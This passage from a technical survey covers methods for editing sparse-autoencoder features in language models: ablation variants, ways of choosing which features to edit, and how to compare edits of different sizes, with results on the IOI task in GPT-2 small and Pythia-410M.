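Removing one feature may also damage the model for reasons largely unrelated to the feature's meaning. Suppose two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both have a coefficient of 5. They sum to (8, 0) because their second entries cancel. Zeroing the first leaves (4, −3), which has a large second entry that was in neither the model's activation nor the full reconstruction. Delisle and Tan find this pattern in the features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction of a model's activations. In GPT-2, zeroing a single feature could raise perplexity by 17%. They then took the 50 most important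 features in each of four models and removed only the part of each feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. A donor edit is less prone to this problem when the features have similar coefficients in both runs, because it changes each coefficient only by the difference.

### Lowering a feature until it stops firing

For the apostrophe feature, Cunningham and colleagues used what they call less-than-rank-one ablation. They lowered the activation along the feature's direction only enough to make the feature inactive.

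The SAE reads and writes each feature along the same unit-length direction *f*, so an active feature has the coefficient *c* = *f* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation and *b* is a bias. Subtracting *t* times *f* from the activation lowers *c* by exactly *t*. The feature stops firing at *t* = *c*, which leaves *x* − *cf*, the same vector that zero ablation gives.

Less-than-rank-one ablation is named in contrast to removing the whole direction, which would subtract (*f* · *x*)*f*, or (*c* − *b*)*f*. Cunningham and colleagues report that the bias *b* is always negative in practice, so removing the whole direction would subtract more. Suppose the encoder in the worked example computes feature 1 as the first entry minus 0.7, which gives 2 in the recipient and 0 in the donor, as required. The less-than-rank-one ablation lowers the recipient's first entry from 2.7 to 0.7, while removing the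 whole direction lowers it to 0. Removing the whole direction therefore also removes 0.6 that comes from feature 3 and 0.1 that comes from the reconstruction error.

The two ablations give different results when an SAE's encoder and decoder directions differ. Zero ablation subtracts along the decoder direction, so if its dot product with the encoder direction is 0.8, encoding the result again would still give 20% of the old coefficient. He et al. describe the less-than-rank-one method as subtracting the activation's projection on the encoder direction, and note that this also affects other features. They left this method out of their comparison because they had trained their dictionaries differently.

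Overlap between features complicates all these edits. In the worked example, subtracting 2*f*₁ lowers the activation's dot product with *f*₃ by 1.2. The edit leaves feature 3's coefficient in the sum unchanged, but an encoder applied to the edited activation might compute a different coefficient for that feature.

### Scaling the edit

Gu and colleagues multiply a feature's coefficient by a factor γ and again add only the resulting change:

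$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, c_j f_j .$$

Multiplying a feature by 1 changes nothing, multiplying it by 0 is zero ablation, and multiplying it by 2 doubles it. A negative factor pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent. Gu and colleagues turn the edited activations back into images over a range of factors to see what a feature represents.

Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the whole sum in Cunningham and colleagues' formula by one number, which scales the complete donor edit. This can strengthen features that are inactive in the recipient, whereas multiplying their coefficients of zero has no effect. Steering, a third option, adds a fixed amount of a direction regardless of how much was already there. The table applies these edits to the worked example, assuming a mean of 0.1 for both features.

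| Edit | Amount of *f*ⱼ added | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor value | *c̄*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ | −2 | +3 |
| Zero | −*c*ⱼ | −2 | 0 |
| Mean | mean − *c*ⱼ | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| Half the coefficient | −0.5*c*ⱼ | −1 | 0 |
| Half the donor edit | 0.5(*c̄*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ) | −1 | +1.5 |
| Steering by 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

Multiplying the edit by a factor above 1 can make up for coefficients that the training penalty has shrunk. In the worked example, multiplying the edit of features 1 and 2 by 1.1 reproduces the donor's activation exactly, but only because the difference between the errors points in the same direction as the edit. In a real model, much of that difference will point in other directions, and a larger factor may match the donor's logit difference while moving the activation further from the donor's.

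Effects are proportional to the size of the edit only when the edit is small. When Guo and colleagues steered four language models in steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the effects matched a linear prediction almost exactly. When the step was as large as a feature's maximum activation, the effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half in 4–24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times the maximum activation, it differed by that much in 65–74% of cases. Experimenters therefore learn little about a feature's effect at high strength by testing it at a much lower one.

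### What the later layers do with the edit

He et al. distinguish causal from direct ablation. This choice affects the meaning of the result more than the choice between setting a feature to zero and setting it to its mean. In a causal ablation, all later modules recompute from the edited activation, as in Cunningham et al.'s procedure. A direct ablation follows the feature's contribution only along the residual stream to one chosen module, so it excludes effects that pass through the modules in between, much as path patching does for attention heads. Testing each feature separately takes one rerun per feature, and He et al. count about 1,000 active features in each residual stream of their small Othello model. Direct ablation takes less compute because each rerun covers one module instead of the model.

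When the later modules do recompute, an edit to one feature soon changes other features too. Li zeroed single features and encoded the next layer's activation with that layer's own SAE. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed the next layer's set of active features in 74–89% of cases. Reducing the coefficient by a tenth changed the set in 19–25% of cases. Features that entered or left the set accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the next layer's code, averaged over the ablations that altered the set.

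Much of that turnover probably comes from the SAE rather than the model. A TopK SAE has a sharp cutoff, so a feature just below it jumps from zero to a sizeable coefficient when its score rises slightly. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients grow smoothly from zero, the features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. Li also took the features that switched on or off in one TopK pair and decoded them back into activations. The resulting change was larger than the model's actual change.

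## How are the features to edit chosen?

The same dictionary can look precise or useless depending on which features are in the set *F*. Guo and colleagues zeroed up to ten features at a time in Gemma-2-9B and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer, in units of its standard deviation within each task. Sets they chose with gradients changed it by 2.17 on average on held-out prompts. Sets of the same size from the same dictionary, which they chose by regressing the log-probability on the activation along each feature's direction, changed it by 0.03.

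Trying every possible set of features would take too long. With a 16-feature TopK SAE, up to 32 features can differ at one position. These form about 1.1 million sets of six or fewer, and each set would need its own run for that one position of one prompt.

### Ranking features by their measured effect

Cunningham and colleagues ranked features with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), Conmy and colleagues' algorithm for finding circuits. A circuit is normally a graph in which some parts feed into others, but Cunningham and colleagues treated the features of one layer as a flat graph, in which each feature contributes independently to the output.

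The method takes a dictionary, a set of recipient prompts and a donor for each. It patches features and measures the KL divergence from the donor's prediction, averaged over 50 IOI prompts. This produces an ordering of the features in which patching the next one usually lowers the divergence further, and *F* consists of the first *k*. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the procedure for every dictionary they compared and for principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), so each had its own ordering.

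Most of the compute goes to rerunning the model. A dictionary twice as wide as the residual stream of Pythia-410M has 2,048 features, so testing each one once on 50 prompts takes about 100,000 runs of the later layers. The experimenter can skip features that are inactive in both the clean and corrupted runs.

The assumption that features contribute independently fails when they interact. A method that tests features one at a time will give a low rank to any two that matter only together. A ranking fitted to 50 prompts will also tend to look better on those prompts than on new ones. In some models, very large activations can distort rankings.

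### Searching for the closest activation

Makelov and colleagues choose features by geometry instead. For each pair of prompts, they look for the few changes that bring the recipient's activation *x* closest to the donor's activation *x̄*:

$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\| x - \sum_{i \in R} c_i f_i + \sum_{j \in A} \bar{c}_j f_j - \bar{x} \Big\|_2 \quad \text{with } |R \cup A| \le k .$$

*R* contains the features to remove, chosen from those active in the recipient, and *A* contains the features to add at their donor strength, chosen from those active in the donor. A feature in both sets counts once, and its strength changes from the recipient's to the donor's, as in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. Makelov and colleagues also tried the search with reconstructions instead of the actual activations, but the results were worse.

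Finding the best sets of features is hard because the problem includes subset sum, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of features. Suppose all the features pointed in the same direction, the available coefficients were 6, 5 and 5, and the edit had to add 10. Picking the best feature at each step would give 6 and then 11, missing the exact solution of 5 + 5.

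Makelov and colleagues therefore use an approximate greedy search, which makes the best single change, then the best next one, and so on. Most of the SAEs they trained on IOI prompts had an L0 below 25, so a pair of prompts gives at most about 50 candidates, and choosing six takes about 300 distance calculations. The model runs only to compute the two activations and to test the finished edit.

The weakness of using distance is that it treats every direction as equally important, and the later layers do not. In the earlier example, the recipient (2.7, 0.7) and the donor (0.5, 4.0) are 4.0 apart. Adding feature 2 cuts the distance to 2.2, while removing feature 1 cuts it only to 3.3, so the search picks feature 2 first. It would do so even if the later layers used only the first entry of the activation and feature 2 therefore had no effect on the output. An objective based on the model's output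 would avoid this but require new model runs at every step of the search.

### Choosing features by what they respond to

The greedy search selects features without using their meaning. An experimenter who wants to edit a particular attribute, such as the name of the indirect object, can instead pick the features whose activity best predicts that attribute.

Makelov and colleagues score this with F1, which combines precision (the share of prompts activating the feature that have the property) and recall (the share of prompts with the property that activate the feature):

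$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Suppose the indirect object is "Mary" in 60 prompts, and a feature fires on 40 prompts, including 36 of those 60. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.72. To change "Mary" to "John", the experimenter removes the features with the highest F1 scores for "Mary" and adds those with the highest F1 scores for "John", up to *k* features in total.

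The method needs labelled prompts, but the experimenter encodes them only once and doesn't need any patching to choose the features. With SAEs trained on IOI prompts, it did nearly as well on IOI as the greedy search, though both methods needed far more features with SAEs trained on general text.

The F1 score depends only on when a feature fires. It doesn't measure how strongly the feature fires or whether later layers use it, and selecting features by F1 can only find those for attributes the experimenter has thought of.

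Choosing features by their written descriptions is riskier still. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions that a language model wrote from the texts that activate each feature. None of the feature groups it found for prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

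Even an accurate description of when a feature fires may not describe what the feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports pushing the activation against three chosen features at once to study whether this produced placeholder text. It did in 7 of 72 samples, 4 of them from a single prompt. Pushing by nearly the same length against five unrelated sets of three features produced none in 360 samples. The effect was therefore specific to the chosen features, but pushing against them usually didn't produce it.

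### Estimating effects from gradients

Gradients estimate the effect of editing every feature without testing each one. Marks and colleagues use two such estimates. Attribution patching assumes that the output measure *m* (a logit difference, for instance) changes linearly with a feature's coefficient:

$$\text{effect}_j \approx (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial c_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial c_j} = f_j \cdot \nabla_x m .$$

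The derivative comes from the unedited recipient run. One run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients give the estimates for all features and reconstruction errors at once.

Integrated gradients replace the single derivative with an average over *N* points between the two coefficients:

$$\text{effect}_j \approx (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial c_j}\bigg|_{\frac{n}{N} c_j + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{c}_j} .$$

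Marks and colleagues use *N* = 10. (They write a plain sum without the factor 1/*N*, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

Attribution patching and integrated gradients can give very different estimates. Suppose *m* stays at 0 until the coefficient reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each unit after that, and the edit moves the coefficient from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2. Attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 because the derivative at the recipient's value is 0. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over ten points, seven of which lie above the threshold, so its estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

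Integrated gradients take more compute because one calculation cannot cover two features when one is downstream of the other. The extra compute grows with *N* and with the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 30 subject–verb agreement prompts in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used them to find their circuits.

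Large edits are the other main problem for linear estimates. They can make the ranking of features wrong, as well as the size of the estimates. Guo and colleagues pushed activations along individual features by different distances in 28 combinations of model and task. They took the features from a set they had preselected with a statistical test of each feature's importance for predicting the output. For each score, the table gives the number of combinations in which the score's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response per unit of distance. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

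| Distance | Gradient | Regression slope | Importance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 times the maximum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The gradients and the responses came from the same prompts, which favours the gradients somewhat. Even so, the gradients were barely better than chance at the largest distance. It is therefore safer to shortlist features by gradient and then test them with real edits of the intended size.

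### One set for the task or a new set for each prompt

Makelov and colleagues run a new search for each pair of prompts. Cunningham and colleagues use one ordering of the features for the whole task. Marks and colleagues average each feature's estimated effect over many examples and keep the features above a threshold. For prompts built from a template, they treat the same feature at two token positions as two separate units. For varied text, they first add up each feature's effects over all positions.

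Features can be chosen separately for each prompt or as one fixed set for all prompts, and the numbers of features from these two approaches aren't comparable. If a dictionary has one feature for each of 100 names, changing "Mary" to "John" in a single prompt takes two features, but a fixed set that can change any of these names to any other needs all 100. Makelov and colleagues chose features separately for each prompt to avoid penalising dictionaries that represent an attribute with different features in different prompts.

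A fixed set of features that also works on new prompts supports a stronger claim than a set chosen separately for each prompt, because it ties particular features to the task. Success with a new set each time shows only that some small edit works for each prompt, and the search uses the donor's activation to find it. That evidence would be stronger if the search repeatedly found the same features. F1-guided choice provides evidence of intermediate strength, since the features depend on the attribute's value but are the same for every prompt with that value.

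When editing a small fixed set of features fails, the result is harder to interpret. The dictionary may mix the attribute with others, or it may separate the attribute cleanly but spread it over more features than the set allows.

### Do discovery scores predict the effects of edits?

Many studies score features by how closely their activity varies with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then edit the features that score highest. Guo and colleagues argue that such scores cannot in general determine what an edit will do. In one of their examples, an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but editing that entry alone does not change the output. Observing more prompts would not reveal this, because the two entries never differ.

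Guo and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks. When they zeroed single features, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while regressions did so in only 17–35%. The regressions scored so low partly because they used only the final token position. They therefore predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, which Guo and colleagues counted as an error. Averaging over positions fixed most of this problem, but the regressions still overstated the effects overall. Among the ten features per task with the steepest slopes, the typical slope was 130 to 400 times the model's actual response to a small push.

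One prompt illustrates the difference. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that the importance test ranked first raised this probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the feature that the test ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

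They also compared whole sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen with gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by regression slope. The gradient-chosen sets also had larger effects than those chosen by the importance test in 23 combinations, but that advantage was not statistically clear once the analysis allowed for variation between tasks.

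The gradient rule may succeed partly because it picks features whose estimated effects add together, whereas the other rules can mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it. The comparison did not test whether an edit left other attributes unchanged, so a larger effect does not show that an edit is more precise.

Features that detect a behaviour well may work poorly for changing it. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared features selected at a target word with features selected just before it. Selecting features before the word made detection worse, and it improved intervention in some models but not in Pythia-70M or GPT-2.

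### Choosing features that fire together

Deng and colleagues select groups of features that span several layers. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activations, across the prompt's tokens, is above 0.9.
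3. Discard features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and treat each remaining connected set of features as a group.
4. Zero each group and measure the KL divergence between the new prediction and the original one.

The correlation requirement in step 2 is easy to meet on a short prompt. Any two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider coactivation alone weak evidence that features are part of a mechanism, and a targeted edit with the predicted effect moderate evidence, so the fourth step is essential. Usually two or three groups had much larger effects than the rest, and Deng and colleagues then decided by hand which groups represented a country or a relation such as "capital city".

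To make the model answer about Nigeria when the prompt asked about China, the researchers zeroed the China group of features and amplified the Nigeria group. On questions about countries, such edits succeeded 96% of the time when changing the country, 93% when changing the relation and 90% when changing both. Editing only the most influential feature for each country and relation lowered these rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. Editing groups of features worked much less well on verb tasks such as forming the past tense, with success rates of 48%, 23% and 19%.

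Adding features does not always help this much. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, using a larger set of features instead of the single best one made only a modest difference, even with the set's size chosen on validation data. That set came from one layer, while Deng and colleagues' groups can span most of the model. Editing a group also changes the activations more than editing a single feature, which could explain some of the group's advantage. Testing random groups of the same size, with edits of the same magnitude, would help show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of features and how much from the larger change.

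## How can edits of different size be compared fairly?

Editing two features isn't necessarily a much smaller change than replacing a module. Each feature is only one of many directions in the residual stream, which has 1,024 dimensions in Pythia-410M, but two features can still make up most of an activation. Suppose a dictionary had one feature for every prompt in a dataset, each pointing along that prompt's whole activation. Removing the recipient's feature and adding the donor's would then replace everything, including the name, its position and any other differences between the prompts. The edit would count as two features but would not separate any of these differences from the others.

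This is why Makelov and colleagues record an edit's size as well as its feature count.

### What a feature count leaves out

Counts are especially hard to compare between a sparse dictionary and principal components. An activation usually contains some amount of every principal component, so two runs of Pythia-410M differ in nearly all 1,024 of them. With a TopK SAE that keeps 16 features active per position, two runs can differ in at most 32 features at each position. Ten features may be a third of what an edit could change, while ten principal components are about 1%. Some of the sparse dictionary's advantage in counts therefore comes from sparsity itself, whether or not its features separate anything useful.

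A large dictionary also offers more choice. There are about 524,000 ways to pick two of 1,024 principal components, but 537 million ways to pick two of 32,768 features. The best pair from the larger set is more likely to fit a given change by chance.

Papers also count feature edits differently. Cunningham and colleagues count a feature once even if the edit changes it at every token of the prompt. Makelov and colleagues limit the number of features edited in each activation, and they edit several attention heads at once. If they edit all 11 name mover and backup name mover heads, a limit of six features allows up to 66 changes.

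### Length, removed weight and agreement

The length of an edit is the distance it moves the activation:

$$\text{length} = \Big\| \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j \Big\|_2 .$$

The total length of an edit at several positions is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths at each position. The lengths of single-feature edits can't be combined this way, because features overlap. If two features have a cosine of 0.9, raising one by 5 moves the activation by 5, but raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 moves it by only 2.2.

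An edit's length is easiest to interpret as a fraction of the distance between the recipient's and the donor's activations. Like the distance in the greedy search, it gives directions that the later layers don't use the same weight as directions they do use.

To measure how much of the recipient's code an edit discards, Makelov and colleagues give each feature a weight:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{c_i f_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b)}{\|\hat{x} - b\|_2^2} .$$

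Here *x̂* is the recipient's reconstruction and *b* is the decoder's bias. The weights of all the features add up to 1, and the size of the edit is the total weight of the features it removes. A weight can be negative or greater than 1, but almost all the weights in their SAEs were between 0 and 1.

The table applies these measures to the earlier worked example, where the recipient's code is (2, 0, 1) and the donor's is (0, 3, 1). The fourth row shows an edit that moves the recipient's activation halfway along the straight line to the donor's.

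| Edit | Features changed | Length, as share of full replacement | Weight removed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 50% | 70% | 36% |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 76% | 0% | 55% |
| Features 1 and 2 | 2 | 91% | 70% | 91% |
| Halfway to the donor | – | 50% | – | 50% |
| Whole module | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Editing feature 1 recovers less than moving the activation halfway to the donor, although both edits have about the same length. Editing both features recovers 91%, but it moves the activation in the same direction as full replacement and almost as far. Measured by length, it is no finer than a slightly weakened replacement of the module.

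The weight measure does not capture the edit to feature 2. This edit adds 3 units of a feature that the recipient lacks, which is the largest single change in the example, but its measured size is zero because it removes nothing. The weight also covers only the reconstruction, not the SAE's error.

A good edit may have to remove a lot of weight. If the name makes up most of a head's output, any edit that changes the name must discard most of that output. Makelov and colleagues get a reference value from "supervised" features, built from labelled prompts. The feature for "Mary" as indirect object is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. A supervised edit swaps one such feature for another. On the rescaled measure, 0 means an SAE edit removed as much weight as the supervised edit, and 1 means it removed the entire code.

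They measure success by agreement with full replacement. They take the donor's activation from a prompt that differs only in the attribute they want to change, and count how often the edited model's top prediction matches the prediction after replacing the whole activation. This measure also needs a baseline, because a model with no edit may often agree. Suppose the unedited model agrees on 88% of prompts, a supervised edit on 96% and an SAE edit on 92%. The SAE edit then achieves half of the supervised edit's improvement, although 92% on its own looks close to perfect. For edits to the repeated name, the unedited model's agreement was often so high that the remaining range was within the margin of error.

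Agreement also depends only on the top token. If full replacement reverses the answer, an edit that lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.1 counts as a disagreement, while an edit that pushes it far beyond the donor's logit difference still counts as agreement.

### Reading a curve of success against size

A single result, such as "four features, 80% agreement", depends on where the experimenter stopped adding features, while a curve shows the whole range. Cunningham and colleagues add features one at a time from their ranking and plot the KL divergence from the donor's prediction against the number of features and, separately, against the mean edit length. Both curves start at the unedited recipient's divergence, and lower is better. A steep fall followed by a flat stretch means that a few features account for most of what the dictionary can change.

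One can compare two curves at the same edit size, to see which dictionary gets closer to the donor, or at the same divergence, to see which dictionary gets there with the smaller edit. The two comparisons can favour different dictionaries if the curves cross, and some crossings are predictable. A full set of principal components can reproduce any difference between two activations, so its curve must eventually reach zero divergence. A sparse dictionary's curve may fall faster at first but level off above zero.

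The two plots can also conflict. Principal components are perpendicular, so adding one never makes the edit shorter, and no edit is longer than full replacement. But dictionary features can partly cancel each other, so a small set may move the activation further than a larger set would, and further than replacing the whole module would.

On IOI, the sparse dictionaries did better than principal components on both plots, but a dictionary trained with a sparsity coefficient of zero did not. Since the non-sparse dictionary was also learned from data, learning alone is unlikely to explain the sparse dictionaries' advantage.

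Makelov and colleagues plot agreement against removed weight for edits of two, four and six features, so the best results are at the upper left. Their results for SAEs trained on general web text show why the plot needs to include removed weight. These SAEs often needed edits of 32 or more features for a clear effect, and the edits often removed a total weight close to 1. Most of the SAEs had an L0 of 2–12 on web text. If the codes were about as sparse on IOI prompts, the recipient and donor would have at most 24 active features between them, so an edit of up to 32 features could exchange the entire code.

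They also ran the same search on SAEs whose feature directions were fixed at their random starting values during training. These SAEs could learn when to use each direction, but not where it pointed. When trained on IOI prompts, they did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the search alone does not explain the ordinary SAEs' success. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, so learning directions from web text gave no visible advantage on this test.

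### Matching the strength of two edits

An experimenter can rescale one edit to match another's strength and then compare their effects, instead of plotting a range of sizes. The result depends on how strength is defined. Zhang and colleagues tested several definitions on edits that use the same model, dictionary, features and prompts, and differ only in how the code is computed.

The reference edit uses the SAE's own encoder. The alternative uses the refitted coefficients described earlier, which minimise the reconstruction error while staying non-negative. Both edits transfer the same fixed group of 6 or 12 features from donor to recipient. In most of the tests, the aim is to switch the model between "is" and "are".

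The effect of an edit is the amount by which it shifts the logit difference towards the donor's answer. The effect gap is the absolute difference between the alternative's effect and the reference's. The researchers also record whether each edit makes the donor's answer outrank the recipient's. They compare four ways of rescaling the alternative:

- Total length: multiply the edit by one factor, so that its length over all positions equals the reference's.
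- Length at each position: use a separate factor for every token position.
- Full KL: use one factor, chosen so that the edit changes the next-token distribution as much as the reference does.
- KL without the answers: do the same after removing "is" and "are" from both distributions and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

The two length controls can differ even when the total lengths already match. Suppose the reference has lengths of 3 and 4 at two positions and the alternative has 4 and 3. Both have a total length of 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so the first control, which matches total length, changes nothing. The second, which matches the length at each position, multiplies the alternative by 3/4 at the first position and by 4/3 at the second.

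The KL divergence here runs from the unedited recipient's distribution to the edited one, so it measures how much an edit changes the output. Cunningham and colleagues' curves instead measure how far the output still is from the donor's. The search for the right factor uses trial runs to test up to nine values between 0 and 2, then narrows the range in up to 12 more steps until the divergence is within 1% of the target.

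For the main test, Zhang and colleagues fixed the sentences and the analysis in advance and used Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 131,072 features. They had chosen this setting after seeing earlier results from it, but the nouns were new to their Llama experiments. The reference edit changed the preferred answer on 175 of the 304 inputs, each of which is a recipient prompt with its donor. The mean gaps give equal weight to the four combinations of singular and plural nouns. The researchers added the last row after seeing the other results.

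| Alternative edit | Mean effect gap (logits) | Answer changes | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | 0.213 | 181 | 3 | 9 |
| Total length | 0.181 | 165 | 11 | 1 |
| Length at each position | 0.134 | 167 | 10 | 2 |
| Full KL | 0.021 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| KL without the answers | 0.029 | 173 | 2 | 0 |

Matching the total length reduced the mean gap only from 0.213 to 0.181 logits, and the alternative and the reference still disagreed on 12 inputs. The disagreements shifted from mostly extra answer changes to mostly missing ones. Matching the full KL reduced the mean gap to 0.021 logits and removed every disagreement. This gap was 0.160 logits smaller than with length matching (95% interval 0.131–0.191).

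These gaps are all small compared with the edits' effects. In an earlier set of inputs for the same Llama setting, the reference edit had a median effect of 3.33 logits. Gaps of this size matter mainly when an edit leaves the two answers almost tied. In one example, which the researchers picked afterwards, "is" was ahead of "are" by 4.923 logits in the unedited model. The reference edit put "are" ahead by 0.233. The alternative edit left "is" ahead by 0.034 when matched by total length, but put "are" ahead by 0.211 when matched by full KL.

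Full KL also gave smaller gaps than total length in all five earlier sets of inputs, which included tests on two Gemma models, but it was not always the best control. One of these sets tested whether Gemma-2-2B continues a sentence about a "male" or "female" worker with "himself" or "herself". On the 24 inputs where all three controls worked, the mean gap was 0.012 logits for length at each position, 0.047 for full KL and 0.085 for total length. The two edits pointed in almost the same direction (mean cosine about 0.998) but spread their length differently over the positions, which only matching length at each position can correct. That matching had failed on 18 of the original 42 inputs, and the remaining 24 were too few for Zhang and colleagues to compute a confidence interval.

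### When equal length does not mean equal effect

The refitted edits are fairly close to the encoder's. For a harder test in Gemma-2-9B, the researchers constructed codes whose edits pointed as far from the reference as they could. The codes still had to reconstruct the activations as well as the encoder's did, and the edits had to have the same length at every position. Over 504 inputs, the mean effect gap was 0.816 logits. Edits of equal length can therefore have considerably different effects, even with the same features and equally good reconstructions.

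Full KL matching succeeded on 478 of these inputs, where it reduced the mean gap from 0.752 to 0.028 logits and the number of disagreements about the answer from 77 to 8. The other 26 inputs started with a much larger mean gap of 1.975 logits. Leaving them out makes matching look better than it was, because the final gap is 0.076 logits when the best attempt for each failed input is included.

### What KL matching takes for granted

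Some of the success of KL matching is built in, because the full distribution includes the two answers used to measure the effect. Let *p* be the unedited model's total probability for both answers. The divergence then splits into three parts:

$$D = D_{\text{total}} + p\,D_{\text{answers}} + (1 - p)\,D_{\text{rest}} .$$

The first part measures the change in the answers' total probability, the second measures the change in the balance between them, and the third measures the change among all other tokens. If the two answers held almost all the probability before and after the edit, the second part would dominate. That part depends only on the logit difference before and after the edit, so two edits that pushed towards the same answer and had equal KL would change the logit difference by almost the same amount.

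One way to test how much this matters is to remove the two answer tokens from the calculation. On the Llama inputs, this raised the gap only from 0.021 to 0.029 logits, so most of the agreement did not depend on those tokens. Other tokens, such as other singular or plural verbs, may still carry related information. On 40 of the gender inputs, the gap was 0.139 logits when matching without the answers, compared with 0.089 with no rescaling.

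KL matching also uses the reference edit's output on the input being evaluated, so its factor can't be fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to diagnose any remaining disagreement. When they chose a single factor from other inputs for the constructed codes in Gemma-2-9B, the mean gap on 346 inputs fell only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, compared with 0.046 when each input had its own factor. The shared factor made the gap larger on 216 of the 346 inputs. Because the encoder's edit is only a reference, a small gap does not show that either code describes the model's computation correctly.

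Two edits with equal KL can have different effects if they use different features. In a small experiment, researchers weakened an edit to six features for subject–verb agreement until its KL matched that of an edit to six random features. They managed this on 25 of 34 inputs. The agreement features shifted the logit difference by 0.730 on average, and the random features by 0.098. This is evidence that the choice of features matters beyond the size of the change, but the experiment used only one random group of features, and both edits were too weak to change any answer.

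## How closely do few-feature edits match full replacement on IOI?

In GPT-2 small, changing two SAE features in each of several attention heads can reproduce most of the effect that fully replacing those heads has on the model's answers. In studies from 2023 to 2025, this worked only with SAEs trained on IOI prompts. With SAEs trained on general text, edits needed many more features, and some failed even with 32 features. The studies also measured success in different ways, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

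### Fewer features than principal components

Cunningham and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, in September 2023. They edited the residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, near the middle of its 24 layers. They trained their dictionaries on about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a public collection of general text for training language models.

Across 50 prompts whose donors changed only the indirect object, the sparse dictionaries reached a given KL divergence with fewer features and shorter edits than principal components did. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the difference.

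Replacing the whole residual stream always gives a KL divergence of zero, so the KL divergence after a feature edit also measures how far that edit is from full replacement. Edits with the sparse dictionaries never reduced it to zero.

The experiment shows that a sparse dictionary provides better directions for this edit than principal components do. Its only baselines were principal components and a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty, so it doesn't show how editing a few features compares with replacing a smaller module, such as one attention head at the final position. Cunningham and colleagues also used random directions and independent component analysis as baselines for interpretability, but they didn't try either on IOI, the only task in the editing comparison.

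The donor prompts also test only part of IOI. "Alice" is the repeated name in both runs, so the model can choose between the names in the same way and only has to output a different one. An edit might succeed by replacing a "Bob" feature with a "Vanessa" feature, without having to separate the identity of the repeated name from its position in the sentence. The S-Inhibition heads of GPT-2 small carry these two signals together.

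### A dictionary built from averages

In May 2024, Makelov and colleagues used full replacement as the standard for judging feature edits to the attention heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. An SAE edit could fall short of full replacement because the dictionary is bad or because the activation doesn't split into a few separate parts. To distinguish these two causes, the team first built a dictionary by hand, using labelled prompts.

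They describe each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (the order). They then approximate a head's activation as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}} .$$

Here *ā* is the average activation over all IOI prompts, and each *u* is the supervised feature for one value of one attribute. The repeated name and the order of the names vary independently of the answer in these prompts, so their contributions to the feature for "Mary" as indirect object average out, leaving mostly the part associated with "Mary". If a linear classifier cannot detect an attribute in the activation, the features for that attribute shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

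The averages were computed on 20,000 prompts and checked on another 5,000. The dataset has 216 names, and the test prompts use a sentence template absent from the training prompts. GPT-2 small ranks the right name first among all tokens on about 91% of the test prompts, with an average logit difference of about 3.3.

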